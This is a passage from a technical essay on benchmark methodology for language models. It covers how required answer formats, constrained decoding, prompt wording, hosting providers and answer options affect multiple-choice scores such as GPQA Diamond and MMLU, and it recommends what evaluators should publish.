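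The three newer closed models lost little or nothing without the mask. Their largest loss on GPQA was 4.4 points, by GPT-5.4 nano in XML, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in any of the four formats. Nobody outside these companies can say why, since they don't publish their training methods. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, suggest that the usual instruction-following training may weaken a model's ability to produce structured output, and they recommend training models on formats directly. If the closed models were trained on formats, that would explain the difference. The effect may also depend on the task, since *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* reports positive, negative and neutral effects on GPT-4o's standard scores across eight reasoning tasks.

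Masking usually adds little to the loss from a required format, but an evaluator can't assume that it will be harmless for every model and format. GPT-5.4 nano did well in masked JSON but lost 12 to 16 points on GPQA in the other three masked formats, and 59 points on the mathematics problems in masked XML. Its replies shrank to less than half their usual length, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt and mask, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on mathematics, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. The newer model's training in structured output probably concentrated on JSON.

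The remedies are harder to judge on GPQA than on mathematics. Averaged over the four formats, Qwen3-32B scored 6 points below its free-text score when it had to use the format from the start, but 1 point above it when it answered first and formatted afterwards. With the same change, Nemotron's loss only shrank from 8 points to 7, while Qwen3-8B scored 7 points above its free-text score. Reformatting an answer shouldn't improve it, so either the models gave some new answers at the second request, as can happen with Answer Regeneration, or the parser had missed correct answers in the free text. In the second case, requiring a format lowers GPQA scores by more than the published figures indicate.

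Hidden reasoning also gave odd results on GPQA. It barely raised Qwen3-32B's free-text score, from 52.0% to 52.2%, and lowered OLMo 3.1 32B's from 53.7% to 42.9%. The limit of 8,192 tokens probably cut off many replies. With hidden reasoning on, JSON and the other formats changed the open models' scores by between −1 and +4 points on average, which suggests the format matters little once the model has reasoned. But the low starting scores make this weaker evidence than the mathematics results.

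### A proof that masking can't hurt, and its conditions

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking can't lower a model's expected accuracy under certain conditions. The proof is short. Fix the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $R$ that the model has already written. The correct answer $Y^*$ consists of tokens $s_1^*, \dots, s_T^*$. At each step along this answer, let $Z_t^*$ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by $Z_t^*$, so the probability of the whole correct answer becomes

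$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t^*} \ge P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

Each $Z_t^*$ is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1, and dividing a probability by it can't make that probability smaller. In the earlier one-token example, D rose from 0.45 to 0.53. In the example with the bracket, both steps have $Z_t^* = 0.9$, so "D)" rises from 0.36 to 0.36/0.81, or 0.44.

The key assumption is that the mask allows every form of the correct answer that the evaluator would accept. If it blocks one, the probability of that form drops to zero and the proof no longer applies. For the improvement to be strict, the mask must also remove a token that had some chance of appearing somewhere along the correct answer. If the model already follows the format perfectly, masking changes nothing.

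In the bracket example, the effect of masking depends on which replies the evaluator accepts. Without a mask, the model might write "A careful count gives 76, so D." A strict evaluator rejects that reply, so masking can only help, but a lenient one accepts it. Masking then replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, because it turns the opening "A" into "A)".

The proof is about random sampling, but its result also holds at temperature 0, which Nguyen and colleagues used for most of their experiments. If the model's most probable token is allowed at every step, masking doesn't change the reply, so a correct reply in the accepted format stays correct.

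The guarantee doesn't hold if the mask also restricts the reasoning, because $R$ is then no longer fixed. A mask might block reasoning that leads to the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step" on competition mathematics. This raised Qwen3-4B's score from 14.8% to 16.7% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

Their main experiments compared masked and unmasked replies to the same prompt, on ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters. (An eleventh model only converted answers in a two-step method.) One prompt asked for a JSON reply with the reasoning inside it. Another asked for free reasoning followed by a short JSON answer, and the mask applied only to that answer. The GSM8K results for five of the models were:

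| Model | All in JSON, no mask | All in JSON, mask | Free reasoning first, no mask | Free reasoning first, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.1% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6% | 63.4% | 68.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 93.9% |

Masking raised every score in the table, mostly by fixing formatting. Only 0.2% of Gemma's JSON replies met the required format, so its score of 0.0% doesn't show that it failed at arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues rejected replies for faults as small as enclosing valid JSON in the markers that chat models put around code. Most evaluators would remove those markers and read the answer.

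Some of the gain also came from hints in the mask. When Llama-3-8B reasoned freely first on Last Letter, enforcing the JSON format left its score at 53.6%. Allowing only four-letter answers raised it to 71.0%, because this corrected slips such as "oya" for "oyaa". On a multiple-choice test, the equivalent rule would allow only the listed labels, which helps little if the model already names one of them. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test GPQA, MMLU or any other knowledge test with lettered options.

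### Why JSON can still lower accuracy

The proof doesn't contradict the losses in *The Format Tax*, because the two measure different things. The total effect of moving from free text to masked JSON has two parts:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{JSON, mask}} - A_{\text{free}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{A_{\text{JSON}} - A_{\text{free}}}_{\text{instruction}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{JSON, mask}} - A_{\text{JSON}}}_{\text{mask}}$$

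Here $A$ is accuracy. The proof covers only the part due to the mask and assumes the reasoning stays fixed. But asking for JSON can change the reasoning before the mask has any effect.

Suppose a model reasons correctly 90% of the time in free text but only 80% of the time inside JSON, because its JSON reasoning is shorter. Suppose also that faulty reasoning always leads to a wrong answer, while correct reasoning leads to the right label in the accepted form 95% of the time, or 99% with a mask. Free text without a mask then scores 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95). JSON scores 76.0% without a mask and 79.2% with one, which is still about 6 points below free text.

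Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern. With masking in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B scored 12 points lower when the reasoning was inside the JSON than when it came first. Its JSON replies were also shorter, averaging 129 tokens compared with 201. Qwen3-8B lost only half a point and Gemma lost nothing, so stronger models seem to be affected less, at least on school mathematics.

Masking lowered scores by 1.6 points in *The Format Tax*, but this doesn't contradict the proof either. The mask covered the whole reply, including the reasoning, and the scoring accepted correct answers outside the required format. Either of these alone breaks the proof's conditions. In both studies, most of the harm from requiring a format came from the prompt.

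### A formatted last line or a formatted reply

On a multiple-choice test, the effect of a required format depends largely on how much of the reply it covers. A request to end with "Answer: D" restricts only the last few tokens and leaves the reasoning in ordinary prose. A JSON reply with a reasoning field restricts the whole reply. The model has to fit all its reasoning inside one quoted string, and it often writes less as a result.

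Nguyen and colleagues tested the lighter request fairly directly. In their two-step method, the model reasons and answers in text, and another model then converts the answer to JSON. In the one-step method, the same prompt also asks the model to add a short JSON answer at the end. On GSM8K, with masking in both methods, all nine models scored slightly higher with the added request. On Last Letter, some models scored higher and others lower, with the largest loss about 4 points. So asking for a formatted ending after free reasoning did little or no harm in these tests. But even a plain-text instruction can do harm if it discourages reasoning, which may be why the models Molfese and colleagues tested scored slightly lower with a format instruction than without one.

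An evaluator who needs JSON for other software can still ask for a plain answer line. Once a parser has extracted the answer, such as D, a program can write `{"answer": "D"}`. This keeps the benefit of formatting the answer after the reasoning without another request to a model, and the conversion can't change the answer.

Masking only the answer line doesn't lower accuracy, but it hides failures. Because the software forces the model to write "Answer:" and one of four letters, every reply has a valid label, even when the model would have refused or hadn't finished reasoning. Blind guesses can then be marked correct, and the parse rate is meaningless because it is always 100%. An evaluator who uses a mask should therefore record how often the model would have written something else. Applying the same mask to every model may also be impossible. In *The Format Tax*, the interfaces for Claude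 Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast offered constrained decoding only for JSON.

The GPQA losses differ widely between models, so a required format can change their ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5.4 nano led Qwen3-32B by 6.1 points in free text and by 14.4 when both had to reply in JSON without a mask. More than half of the 14.4-point gap comes from how the models handle the format, but a reader who saw only the JSON scores would attribute all of it to scientific knowledge. Nemotron 3 Nano came fourth of the ten models in free text and seventh in JSON, behind OLMo 3.1 32B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 nano. With 198 questions, chance could explain some of these changes. But the newer closed models kept their scores while most of the open ones lost points, so a test that requires JSON is likely to exaggerate the lead of closed models over open ones.

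## When is a comparison between models fair?

An evaluator who compares chat models can give them all the same prompt, look for the best prompt for each one, or average over many prompts. People defend all three rules as fair, yet the rules can pick different winners. Suppose two models take the same test with three prompts:

| Prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 74% |
| Second | 78% | 84% |
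| Third | 76% | 70% |
| Best of the three | 80% | 84% |
| Average | 78% | 76% |

Model X leads by 6 points with the first and third prompts, and model Y leads by 6 with the second. Y scores higher if each model gets its best prompt, but X has the higher average.

### One prompt, the best prompt or many prompts

Using the same prompt for every model takes little work and is easy to check, and it prevents the evaluator from tailoring prompts to favour one model. Artificial Analysis does this, but varies the temperature. It uses 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value.

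The same prompt may suit some models better than others. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that a layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. An evaluator who uses only one layout may therefore favour a model by accident.

Developers can also gain an advantage on purpose. Evaluators publish their wrappers, so a developer can train a model on questions in the same format, which may raise its score without improving its knowledge of the subject. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible case. Yi-6B ranked third of 11 models on MMLU with the usual letters, but fell to seventh or eighth when the researchers replaced the letters with rare symbols, or scored each option's text without showing the model the full list. Mistral-7B and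 Llama-2-7B, which are about the same size, never moved more than two places. The researchers couldn't confirm that Yi-6B had been trained on the format, because its training data isn't public.

Giving each model its best prompt reduces this problem, since every model can use a format it handles well. It also suits tests of what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, makes this case in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Results from a prompt that works badly for a model reveal little about what the model could do with a better one.

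Searching for the best prompt inflates a model's score through luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and chance moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The best of the ten scores will then be about 3 points too high on average. A company that tried ten prompts on its own model and one on a rival's would therefore give its own model an average advantage of about 3 points.

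To prevent this, the International Network recommends choosing prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and the rest for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave only about 40 to 60 questions for the score, too few to tell good models apart. An evaluator could instead tune prompts on the 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set and keep all 198 Diamond questions for the final test. Each model should also get the same number of tuning attempts.

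Averaging over many prompts stops any single wording from deciding the result and reflects how differently users phrase questions. But the average still depends on which prompts the evaluator chooses. If ten of twelve prompts ask for only a letter, the average favours models that don't need to write out their reasoning. Using twelve prompts also takes twelve times as many model runs as using one.

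Sclar and colleagues prefer to report the range from a model's worst score to its best across layouts. They devised a cheaper way to estimate this range. It uses half of a fixed budget to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst, and soon stops testing layouts that look average. Searching 320 layouts with GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average. Ranges are comparable only if every model gets the same search, because trying more layouts can widen a range but never narrow it.

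The International Network advises evaluators to use the same scoring for every model, whatever rule they follow for prompts. This is sound advice, but the same parser can be accurate for one model and poor for another, as Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found with Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 32B.

### Gemini, GPT-4 and the HELM rerun

When Google introduced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's MMLU score of 90.04% with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But GPT-4 had answered after five solved examples, while Gemini had used chain of thought with "uncertainty routing", in which the model writes many chains of thought and gives the most common answer if enough of them agree. With the ordinary five examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which put it 2.7 points behind GPT-4 instead of 3.6 points ahead.

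Stanford CRFM criticised this comparison in 2024. The choice would have been defensible if both models had used the method that suited them best, but only Gemini's score used the more elaborate method.

Stanford CRFM then ran 25 models on all 57 MMLU subjects with HELM. Each model saw the same five examples per subject and had to generate a letter. These are the results for seven of the stronger models:

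| Model | Developer's score | HELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2% | 78.6% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.0% | 75.9% | −3.1 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6% | 77.8% | +0.2 |

Of the seven models, Mixtral 8x22B has the lowest score reported by its developer, but it came fifth on HELM, ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 2.1. Claude 2.1 scored 5.0 points lower on HELM than its developer reported, the largest difference for any of the 25 models.

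All eight closed models scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average, while the 17 open models scored 0.5 points higher on average. Developers of closed models may have chosen prompts that raised their models' scores, or HELM's prompt may have worked poorly for those models. The model versions may also have differed, since OpenAI and Google had tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Developers often published too little about their prompts for anyone to determine the cause.

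HELM couldn't use one prompt for every model. Anthropic's interface for Claude 2 rejected prompts that weren't laid out as a conversation, so HELM had to change the layout. Claude 3 accepted the standard prompt but answered in full sentences, so HELM added an instruction that the other models didn't get: "Answer with only a single letter." This hardly gave Claude 3 an unfair advantage, because the other models were already answering in that form. Adding the line to every model's prompt would have made the comparison cleaner, but HELM would have had to rerun them all.

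A model can get different scores even with the same kind of prompt. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 71.8% in Google's paper, 70.0% on HELM and 65.2% in a test by outside researchers, all with five examples in the prompt.

### How much of a gap is chance?

By late 2025, prompts seemed to matter less, at least for reasoning models. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting on GPQA Diamond, using several prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when the set-up stayed the same.

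A test with 198 questions is too small to measure such differences well. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 0.030$$

A score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 83%. All of Epoch AI's results fall inside that interval.

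This standard error describes how much the score would vary if the evaluator drew a new set of 198 similar questions each time. It would be the right one for comparing two models that had answered different questions. The standard error of the gap between their scores would then be about 4.2 points (3.0 × √2), so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance.

Evaluators normally give every model the same questions, and a hard question lowers all their scores. A paired test, such as McNemar's test in *The Format Tax*, removes this shared variation by counting only the questions on which the two models' results differ. If two models score 80% and 74% on 200 questions, the gap is significant when the first model alone is right on 22 questions and the second alone on 10, but not when those counts are 36 and 24. Readers can't work out these counts from the two percentages, which is a good reason to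 publish each model's result on every question.

Repeating the test helps in some ways and not in others. Suppose that a model always gets 65% of the questions right, always gets 11% wrong and has an even chance on the other 24%. It averages 77%. With $k$ runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{questions}} + V_{\text{runs}}/k}{n}}$$

Here $V_{\text{questions}}$ is the variance due to some questions being easier than others, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance due to the model answering the same question differently each time. In this example they are 0.117 and 0.060. Going from one run to 16 cuts the standard error only from 3.0 points to 2.5, because the questions stay the same.

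Repeated runs are much more useful for comparing two prompts on the same questions. If neither prompt is better than the other on any question, any gap between their scores comes from variation between runs. The standard error of that gap falls from 2.5 points with one run of each prompt to 0.6 with 16 runs of each. With 16 runs per prompt, an evaluator could therefore detect an effect of 2 points on these questions.

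Epoch AI's test makes a very large prompt effect unlikely for gpt-oss, but it can't rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points. The leading models on GPQA Diamond are about a point apart, so an effect of that size would be enough to change their order. In a 2026 report, AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST recommends analyzing benchmark results with generalized linear mixed models, which can separate differences between questions from other sources of variation. NIST tested this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

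### The same model from different companies

Epoch AI found that the company hosting a model affected its score more than the prompt did. Several companies may host the same open model, since anyone can download it and sell access to it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different companies, with four runs each and everything else unchanged. Every model's score varied by company, some more than others.

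Most of the causes were unrelated to knowledge of science. Some companies refused requests when traffic was heavy, or returned empty or unfinished replies. Others cut replies off at a lower token limit than they advertised. This matters for gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's version of gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, the reasoning setting got lost on the way, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

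In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers, so the differences include technical failures. For its public results, it nearly always resolves the errors before publishing a score. Hosts had more problems serving newer models, and served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3. A ranking published in the week of a model's release may therefore underrate that model.

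Evaluators can use developers' own services as a reference, and the International Network advises them to investigate large differences from published scores. Evaluators who investigate only when a score looks too low risk missing errors that raise scores.

Some differences between reported scores remain unexplained. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed, but it couldn't trace the cause because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

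### Does the wording change the answers or only the scores?

Earlier studies found much larger prompt effects than Epoch AI did. Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, including capital letters, spacing, punctuation and the style of numbering. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice, with ten layouts per task. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

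The layout could also change which model scored higher. If LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% probability that the other model would lead by at least 2 points with another layout. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant in a paired test, so chance can't explain most of them.

Alzahrani and colleagues made small changes to MMLU and found that some of the 11 models tested moved by as many as eight places in the ranking. Shuffling the options in three subjects reversed the order of 12 of the 55 pairs of models. Those subjects have only about 300 questions, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance. Other changes to the test had little effect on the ranking, including writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" and using solved examples from an unrelated subject.

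Both studies relied mainly on answer probabilities, which are a poor guide to what a chat model would write. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They gave seven models the same questions with 12 prompts that differed in wording, labels and the form of the answer. They scored the four open models, all with seven to nine billion parameters, by the probabilities the models gave the options. They also had all seven models write replies, which Gemini 2.0 Flash compared with the correct answers.

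On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts when the researchers scored its answers using probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini graded its written replies, the standard deviation was half a point.

The rankings became steadier too. The table gives the average rank correlation between prompts, which is 1 if two prompts put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The last column gives the share of questions on which Gemma-2-9B was right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12, based on people's reading of its replies to 50 questions from each test.

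| Test | Four open models, probabilities | Four open models, written replies | All seven models, written replies | Same result with all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |

The result for ARC-Challenge strongly supports Hua and colleagues, but the one for GPQA Diamond is less clear. The ranking of the four open models on GPQA was only moderately stable, even with written replies. The stability figure for all seven models is higher, partly because the three closed models were probably well ahead of the open ones, which makes much of the ranking easy. Changing the prompt also changed whether Gemma was right on 48% of the GPQA questions. Gemma may have been close to guessing on many of these, so its average score could stay steady while its individual answers changed.

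Close rankings can also change with the prompt on easy tests. With written replies, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.6% on ARC-Challenge and Ministral-8B averaged 83.5%, each with a standard deviation of about one point across prompts. If the two scores varied independently, Llama would score higher on roughly one prompt in four.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older chat models to see whether newer ones were simply more robust. Llama-2-7B's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points when scored by probabilities to 1.8 when scored by written replies, and Mistral-7B's fell from 3.9 to 1.0. The scoring method therefore explains much of the difference between the early and later studies. But a language-model grader adds some variation of its own. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the instructions changed which of two replies a grader preferred on two or three of ten questions.

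### Twelve models and 26 set-ups

A 2026 study seems at first to contradict Hua and colleagues. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open chat models on 3,679 questions from four benchmarks. There were 26 set-ups: four prompts, each with six orders of the options, and two ways of scoring the full option texts by probability. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy ranged from 31% to 89%. The winner also depended on the set-up:

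| End of the prompt | Winner | Winning score with the original option order |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer with the letter only:" | Gemma 4 31B in all six orders | 88.0% |
| "The correct option is" | Gemma 4 31B in all six orders | 82.3% |
| "Your choice:" | Gemma 4 31B in four orders, Qwen3-14B in two | 75.1% |
| "Answer (1-4):" | Qwen3-14B in all six orders | 62.7% |
| Option texts scored by probability | Llama 3.3 70B once, Mixtral 8x7B once | 61.0% and 60.5% |

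The last two wins were by one and three questions, so they are effectively ties. The others are harder to dismiss, since Gemma won by at least 158 questions in every order with the first prompt, and Qwen won by at least 91 with the numbered prompt.

However, the study limited each reply to eight tokens and counted any reply without a readable label as wrong. A reply that opened with "Based on the information in the question" would hit the limit before reaching an answer. The parser also converted the whole reply to capitals before looking for a single letter from A to D, so it could mistake the word "a" for option A.

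Parupudi attributes the change of winner to the switch from letters to numbers. But the lettered prompt also asks for "the letter only", while the numbered one doesn't ask for a number only. Some models may have lost points on the numbered prompt because they began explaining their answers and ran out of tokens. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work, although the published data record how often the parser found nothing. Until someone separates them, the study is good evidence that set-ups like these can produce almost any ranking, but weak evidence that the models chose different answers.

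Parupudi also argues that the ranking of neighbouring models depends on fragile questions, meaning those that a model gets right in some set-ups and wrong in others. On average, such questions account for 95.7% of the gap between neighbours, and the models are practically tied on the remaining questions. This is less surprising given how broad the definition is. A question counts as fragile whether a model gets it right in 25 of 26 set-ups or in only two. If one model gets a question right in 25 set-ups and its neighbour in two, the question shows a clear difference between them, yet the comparison on the remaining questions excludes it.

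*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures how much changing the prompt alters the way parts of the input combine to affect the model's output, instead of matching answers. No model family among the 50 open models tested was consistently the least sensitive. The results suggest that prompts affect what happens inside the models, but they don't show how many points a test score would change.

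Rigid scoring probably caused most of the large effects, so an evaluator should fix the scoring before spending money on more prompts. After that, it is reasonable to base a public ranking on the same prompt for every model and check it with two or three other wordings. If two models change places when the wording changes, the evaluator should report that their order is unclear. Tuning a prompt for each model makes more sense when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

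### What shared standards settle

Published scores for the same model and test can differ too much to be useful for comparison. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected ARC-Challenge scores from six sources, in which Llama-2-13B scored anywhere from 48.8% to 67.6%. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Llama-2-13B was less than a point behind Llama-3-8B (59.4% against 60.2%), but in Meta's documentation it was 11 points behind (67.6% against 78.6%).

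The main cause was the difference between choosing a letter and scoring each option's text separately. OLMES, a standard for base models, settles such choices for ten multiple-choice tests. It specifies the question layout, the labels, the space before each letter, which questions to use and how to correct for option length. It also supplies five solved examples per test, chosen by hand so that the answers don't favour one letter.

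The OLMES standard gives each model a format that suits it, but chooses that format by the same rule for every model. Small base models can't use lettered options well, so OLMES scores them by the option texts, while stronger models choose a letter. OLMES was not designed for chat models, so it doesn't specify how to extract an answer from a long reply or which system message to use.

Shared software makes tests easier to repeat, but naming the software isn't enough to identify the test. EleutherAI changed the MMLU prompt and scoring in its Harness after the leaderboard dispute of 2023, and the Harness has several templates for GPQA. Inspect handles requests, scoring and logs, but each developer decides what the prompt contains. Epoch AI, for instance, uses modified versions of some Inspect Evals tests. HELM's MMLU leaderboard, by contrast, uses the same prompts for nearly every model and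 publishes each prompt and reply.

Governments have also started to publish guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft gives voluntary guidance on choosing tests, running them and reporting results. The International Network's July 2026 document builds on it. Both offer principles for many kinds of test, so an evaluator who follows them still has to choose a wrapper and a parser.

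Another approach is to standardise the record of a test instead of the test itself. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents a common file format and a public collection of results, partly because different programs produce different scores for what is supposedly the same test. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each record has four parts: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings used to generate replies, and what the scores mean. Including the reply to each prompt is optional, but it should be required for multiple-choice tests because nobody can check a parser without the replies.

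### What to publish with a score

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to tell a wrong answer from an unreadable one. This invented record for a run on GPQA Diamond has what is needed:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Exact version, hosting company and dates of the test |
| Prompt | Full text, with one question filled in; no system message or solved examples |
| Option order | Shuffled with seed 1234; same order for every model |
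| Chat template | Version 2, with the file attached |
| Settings | Temperature 0.6, high reasoning, limit of 64,000 tokens, 16 runs |
| Parser | Code attached; unreadable replies count as wrong |
| Parse rate | 99.1%; 0.6% cut off, 0.2% refused, 0.1% unclear |
| Software | Name, version and the exact revision of the code |
| Score | 77.0%, with a standard error of 2.5 points |
| Replies | All 3,168, with the extracted label and the result for each |

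The hosting company is easy to leave out of the record, but it can affect the score more than the prompt does. If a closed model's chat template is hidden, as it usually is, the record should state that the provider applied it. Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies, because companies process many requests together, which can slightly change a model's calculations. If the evaluator tuned the prompt, the record should also list the discarded versions, so that readers can judge how much luck affected the final choice.

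The raw replies are the most useful part of the record because other people can use them to try a different parser, run a paired test or change the rule for unreadable replies without paying to run the model again. But publishing them can put the questions and answers into the training data of future models. Epoch AI keeps automated programs out by making visitors solve a puzzle before they can read its logs. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows the models' work on only ten public questions.

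## What does a forced choice leave out?

A fixed answer line and a strict parser make scoring reliable, meaning that the same reply, such as "Answer: D", always gets the same score. But they don't improve the test's validity, which is how well the score measures what the evaluator claims it measures. A high score on a chemistry test may partly reflect skill at choosing between options, which doesn't help a user who asks a chemistry question without listing any.

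The question about the list from 25 to 100 has the options 22, 23, 75 and 76. A model that can't count the list exactly can still rule out 22 and 23 as far too small, which raises its chance of guessing right from 25% to 50%. Even without the question, the options contain a hint. Two pairs of numbers that differ by one suggest a counting problem in which people forget to add 1, so the larger number of a pair is the better guess.

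### Answering without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options alone reveal about the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions left out of training.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Options only |
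|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | about 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | about 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about pictures) | about 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, which makes blind guessing harder, but its options reveal the right answer more often. Chandak and colleagues point out that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and machine-written options may differ from the right answer in ways that a model can learn. A human reader can spot some of the clues. For example, one question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands. Nine of the ten options are in joules per kelvin, and the right one is 0, with no unit.

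These figures show how much a model could exploit, but it may exploit less in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Larger models do well without such training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options, without the questions, for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy in only 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs.

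The researchers then read 180 examples of the models' written reasoning on ARC. In some, the model relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

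Balepur and colleagues conclude that when a model succeeds without seeing the question, this isn't always a flaw in the test or the model. That is fair to the models, because reconstructing a hidden question takes knowledge and reasoning. (The reasoning traces passed several checks, though they may still not reflect how a model chose.) But the score is still a poor measure of how well a model answers questions, since users supply the question and want the answer.

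### Using the options when the question is there

In a normal test the model sees the options, which can let it skip part of the work. Suppose a question asks for the positive number $x$ that satisfies $x(x+3) = 40$, and the options are 4, 5, 6 and 7. The model can try each option and find that 5 × 8 = 40 without solving the equation algebraically.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options. They needed a way to separate use of the options from lucky guesses. If $A_{FT}$ is a model's accuracy in free text and $k$ is the number of options, a model that guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer should score $A_{FT} + (1 - A_{FT})/k$ on the multiple-choice version. Exploitation is whatever the actual score, $A_{MC}$, adds to that:

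$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

A model that answers 60% of four-option questions correctly in free text should score 70% on the multiple-choice version if it guesses blindly on the rest. If it scores 80% instead, $E$ is the 10-point difference.

Large models that reasoned after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than in free text. When models reasoned before seeing the options, multiple choice remained a good guide to their free-text performance. This is a problem for the standard wrappers, which all show the options first. An evaluator could send the question alone, let the model work out an answer, and then send the options in a second message. That works best for models without hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model will reason again once it sees the options.

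Making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce exploitation of the answer choices. Replacing one option with "No other option is correct" helped more, because the other options might then all be wrong.

That assumption also hides a weakness. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that a model may pick the option that looks least wrong without recognising it as right. Kim and Jung tested a similar idea by removing the right answer from mathematics questions and letting models abstain. Models lost a point for a wrong choice and nothing for abstaining. The table shows how often each model then chose one of the wrong options, counting only questions it had answered correctly in all three earlier runs.

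| Model | Told that there may be no valid option | Told only about the penalty |
|---|---|---|
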